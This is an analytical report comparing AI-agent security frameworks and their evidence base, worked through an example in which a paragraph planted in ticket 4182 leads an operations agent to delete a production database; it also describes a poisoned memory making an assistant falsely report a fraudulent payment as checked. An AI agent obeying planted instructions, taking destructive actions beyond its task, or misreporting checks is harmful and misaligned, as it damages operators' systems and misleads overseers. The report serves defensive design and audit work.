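MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling but warn that it concentrates on weaknesses in language models and may miss some that are specific to agents. That warning is partly out of date, because MITRE added a group of techniques aimed at agents in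 October 2025, seven months before the agencies published their warning. ATLAS also lists mitigations for agents, including human approval of their actions and limits on tool calls after untrusted data enters the model's input.

The agencies made the same criticism of OWASP's older list, which covers language-model applications. Their reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

### The comparison

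The table compares OWASP's list for agents with the two most specific government documents, which are the six agencies' joint guidance and NIST's August post on bad identity practices. "Recommended" means the document calls for the control. "Implied" means the document calls for something that depends on the control, or points to a technology that provides it. None of the three documents is binding, so no cell is marked "required".

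The OWASP column is based on the mitigations that Descope quotes and on Sotiropoulos's summary of the list. The joint guidance and the NIST post don't number their clauses, so the table gives their headings.

| Control | OWASP's list for agents | Joint guidance | NIST post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity per agent | Recommended (ASI03, ASI07) | Recommended ("Identity management") | Recommended ("Credential Sharing") |
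| Mutual authentication | Recommended (ASI04, ASI07) | Recommended ("Identity management") | Implied by its support for SPIFFE ("Credential Sharing") |
| Verified tools | Recommended (ASI04) | Recommended ("Manage third-party components") | Absent |
| Short-lived credentials | Recommended (ASI02, ASI03, ASI08) | Recommended ("Privileges and authentication", Appendix A) | Recommended ("Static and Long-lived Credentials") |
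| Delegation that names the user | Implied (ASI03) | Implied by "recorded grant chains" ("Manage third-party components") | Recommended ("Credential Sharing") |
| Decision on every action | Recommended for high-impact calls (ASI08) | Recommended ("Privileges and authentication") | Implied ("Broadly Scoped Access") |
| Human approval | Recommended (ASI01, ASI05) | Recommended ("Human in the loop") | Implied, with a warning about overuse ("Relying on Human-in-the-Loop") |
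| Revocation | Recommended (ASI10) | Recommended (Appendix A) | Absent |
| Logs that identify the actor | Implied (Sotiropoulos's summary) | Implied ("Accountability", "Monitoring and auditing") | Implied ("Credential Sharing") |

The NIST post's two gaps, tool origin and revocation, mostly reflect its purpose. The post describes five mistakes in managing identity, and where a tool comes from is a different subject. NIST's separate guidelines on tokens cover revocation.

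The last row is a more serious weakness because all three documents have it. They recommend detailed logs or stress accountability, but none clearly requires each entry to name both the agent and the person it acted for. In an example from Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), an agent deletes something while trying to fix a problem. The company has logs, but its identities weren't coherent enough to make them useful, so investigators can't establish who authorised the deletion, under what role, or whether it was within the intended scope.

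In the ticket 4182 example, an entry such as "ops-agent deleted production database" would not be enough to answer those questions. A useful entry would also identify the engineer, the running instance of the agent, the task, the token, the arguments and the rule that allowed the call. If it also recorded that the model had just read ticket 4182, investigators could find the planted paragraph in minutes.

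Surapani and colleagues set a higher standard, which requires that people can trace each consequential action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

### Agreement among overlapping groups

The frameworks in the table broadly agree, but the groups behind them are less independent than their number suggests. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the reviewers of the OWASP list included a specialist from NIST, members of Microsoft's AI red team and an Amazon employee active in the Coalition for Secure AI. OWASP says the European Commission was also represented.

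Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, also wrote the implementation guide for the British code of practice that led to the ETSI standard. The joint guidance refers readers to OWASP, MITRE and ETSI for further advice.

This overlap lets specialists correct one another and saves companies from having to reconcile six vocabularies. But the same recommendation in five frameworks may reflect the judgement of one group of people, so it provides much less evidence than five separate studies would.

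### How exact the demands are

The frameworks are most precise about protocols, which an engineer can configure and test. The agencies call for mutual TLS on every request to another agent or service, and OWASP recommends the same protocol under ASI04. NIST names OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP.

The documents all recommend short-lived credentials but describe the lifetime differently. OWASP's mitigation for ASI02 calls for credentials that expire immediately after use. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete. NIST notes that many agents run only briefly and says their credentials should reflect this.

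Suppose the operations agent takes ten minutes and five tool calls to repair a service. OWASP's wording would require a new credential for each call, while the agencies' wording would allow one credential for the full ten minutes. NIST's comparison with the agent's lifetime gives no useful limit if the agent runs all year. A company therefore has to set its own maximum, such as ten minutes or the end of the job, whichever comes first.

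Permissions are harder to specify. The agencies ask for the "narrowest possible level", but a token that can restart any staging service may seem narrow to one auditor and broad to another. A company can make this testable by listing the permissions each kind of task needs and checking that every token contains only those. Writing the list would still take judgement, but an auditor could see when a token went beyond it.

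Some recommendations, such as the agencies' rule against unregistered agents, also depend on immature products. Sotiropoulos describes identity and naming systems for agents as emerging but immature. Registries have strong support in standards, but their implementations are weak, and products that add governance and auditing are proprietary and incomplete. A company that tries to enforce the rule may have to combine several registries and decide which one to trust when they disagree.

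### Who has to act, and who can check

The joint guidance assigns responsibility more clearly than most of the other documents because it states the audience for each section. Its advice on identity is mainly for agent developers, while its advice on isolation and human approval is mainly for vendors and operators. The AI Controls Matrix assigns responsibility for each control, for example to the model provider or the company that built the application. OWASP's ten entries describe threats to the whole system, so each team has to divide up the work itself.

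The division matters because an operator can't always add a control that the developer left out. Suppose a company buys a deployment tool server that accepts only one key, with permission to restart services and delete databases. The company can use a gateway to block some calls, but only the developer can change the server to accept narrower keys. The agencies advise operators to consult the design recommendations when they choose an agent. That is also the best time to demand separate keys, because the vendor still wants the sale.

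The AI Controls Matrix is the easiest framework for auditors to use, because it comes with a questionnaire in which suppliers describe their controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance runs an assurance programme based on the matrix. The surveys of agent deployments show that a supplier's own answers are weaker evidence than an outside auditor's tests.

OWASP's list is a set of threats, such as ASI01, not an audit standard that a company can comply with. OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* partly addresses this with a two-way mapping between the list and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. An auditor can use the mapping to find the requirements related to each threat. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also announced an adoption programme with its own certification.

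A company may still be certified with its most important fault undetected. An auditor can confirm that the company has a policy engine and that every tool call passes through it, without learning that the policy allows the operations agent to delete databases. Finding that fault requires reading the rules or attempting a deletion on a test system. The auditor should therefore ask for a set of forbidden calls, run them, and record which ones the software refuses.

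### How much depends on a person

The agencies rely heavily on human oversight, which they call an essential prerequisite. They recommend live monitoring, the ability to interrupt a task, mandatory approval for steps that involve decisions, and a way to reverse actions. Taken literally, the approval recommendation could apply every time the agent selects a tool. Their later advice, to require approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, is easier to follow.

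Sotiropoulos's summary of the OWASP list includes "per-action approval", which could also produce hundreds of requests a day. The same slides list scaling human oversight among the new problems that agents create. In their example for ASI09, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance employee that a fraudulent payment has passed its policy checks, and the employee approves it.

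The employee in this example read the request and still made the wrong decision, so fewer and clearer approval requests wouldn't have been enough. Separate software should have checked the request, for example by comparing the bank account with the supplier's records, and the approval page should have shown the result instead of the assistant's description of a check.

NIST is the most sceptical of human approval because of the risk of consent fatigue, although no experiment has measured how often engineers approve harmful requests from agents.

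Google's fixed rules outside the model would leave fewer actions for a person to judge. So would following the agencies' advice to give agents explicit "do-not-do" rules and hard limits they can't override.

### Applying the frameworks to the deletion

In the ticket 4182 example, the planted paragraph matches OWASP's ASI01 because it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The deletion matches ASI02 because the agent misuses a genuine tool. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

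The mitigation that Descope quotes for ASI02 wouldn't prevent the deletion. If the operations agent is allowed to delete databases, it can obtain a temporary credential, delete the production database and then discard the credential. The mitigation for ASI01 could work, but software has to recognise that the goal has changed, because a misled model may not report it. A practical substitute is to require approval for any tool that the original task didn't call for.

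ASI03 offers a better remedy, which is to give the agent a token for this task that only lets it read tickets and restart staging services. The deployment system would then reject any attempt to delete something, even if the engineer didn't notice the attack. A team that classified the incident as prompt injection and read only ASI01 might miss this remedy.

The joint guidance is the most likely to lead a team to block the deletion, because it names the "deletion of critical records" as an action that needs human approval. The engineer, who asked for a restart in staging, would see a request to delete the production database and would probably refuse. A team could also follow the advice on deny lists and block `delete_database` for every agent, which would work even if the engineer wasn't paying attention. But the team would first have to pick these measures out of the guidance's long, unranked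 list.

The agencies' advice would also help if the attacker tried to hide the evidence, because they recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

NIST's post warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets. It recommends narrower permissions, which would prevent such a deletion if the team set them for each task. If the team instead gave the agent one permanent set of permissions for all its work, that set might include the access needed for database repair, and a planted instruction to delete data could then succeed.

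ATLAS's limit on tool calls after the model has read untrusted data would also block the deletion. It would block the staging restart too if applied strictly, because the agent must read the ticket first. The team would need to decide which tools the agent can still use after reading the ticket, perhaps allowing staging restarts but not changes to production. Google's framework and the Coalition for Secure AI's principles support the same restriction, but the team would have to write its own rule based on the principle of limited powers.

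### What the nine controls leave out

Surapani and colleagues say a permission decision should combine a record of who holds authority and who passed it on with a record of where information came from and where it may go. Most of the nine controls concern the record of authority, and none directly checks whether a stranger's ticket prompted the call.

The agencies recommend something similar, that agents consider how much they trust each source of data. But if the model makes that judgment, the planted text can influence it. CaMeL and other designs that track data make the judgment in ordinary software. ATLAS's restriction does too, if the host records which sources are untrusted.

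Surapani and colleagues also identify limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent runs. Deciding on each action separately doesn't prevent an agent from sending out a customer database one record at a time. The agencies recommend rate limits and Sotiropoulos recommends throttling, which both help with repetition but not with harmful combinations, such as reading the payroll and then emailing it.

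### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

The following table compares the nine controls with the experiments and incidents.

| Control | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from incidents | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity per agent | None that isolates it | None clear | Judgement |
| Mutual authentication | None for agents | None clear | Judgement and long use in ordinary software |
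| Verified tools | Look-alike tools were behind most of the ASB attacks that got past Progent | The postmark-mcp publisher added malicious code after 15 clean releases | Some |
| Short-lived credentials | None | The Drift thieves used stolen tokens, but also sought refresh tokens | Some |
| Delegation that names the user | aiAuthZ blocked nine incidents with identity checks and four without | None clear | Some |
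| Decision on every action | Several designs reduced successful attacks | A check on each result would probably have prevented Asana's exposure | Strongest |
| Human approval | Mostly simulated approvers | None clear | Weak |
| Revocation | VERA found that simple rules often cancel the wrong agents' authority | Money was still leaving Binance almost four hours after the first theft | Good evidence of the problem, less for any remedy |
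| Logs that identify the actor | None | None clear | Judgement |

For verified tools, the postmark-mcp case suggests that staying on a reviewed version is a better safeguard than relying on the publisher's signature. The agencies already recommend this through an approved list of tools and versions, and Sotiropoulos does so through pinned versions.

The aiAuthZ result supports checking who is asking, which is the purpose of naming the user in a delegation. It doesn't show that OAuth's delegation format is better than others, because the gateway relied on signed messages. Similarly, experiments on whether to allow each action tested only particular rules on particular tasks. Progent's results on AgentDyn show that a company can follow the recommendation to decide on every action and still end up with an agent of little use.

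Judgement is a reasonable basis for adopting mutual authentication and clear logs. Both have been used for decades, and a company can't connect an agent's action to a person without reliable identities. But researchers could test some of the benefits, for example by giving two groups of investigators the same simulated deletion and measuring how long each takes to find the cause. One group's logs would name only a shared account, while the other's would name the engineer, agent and task.
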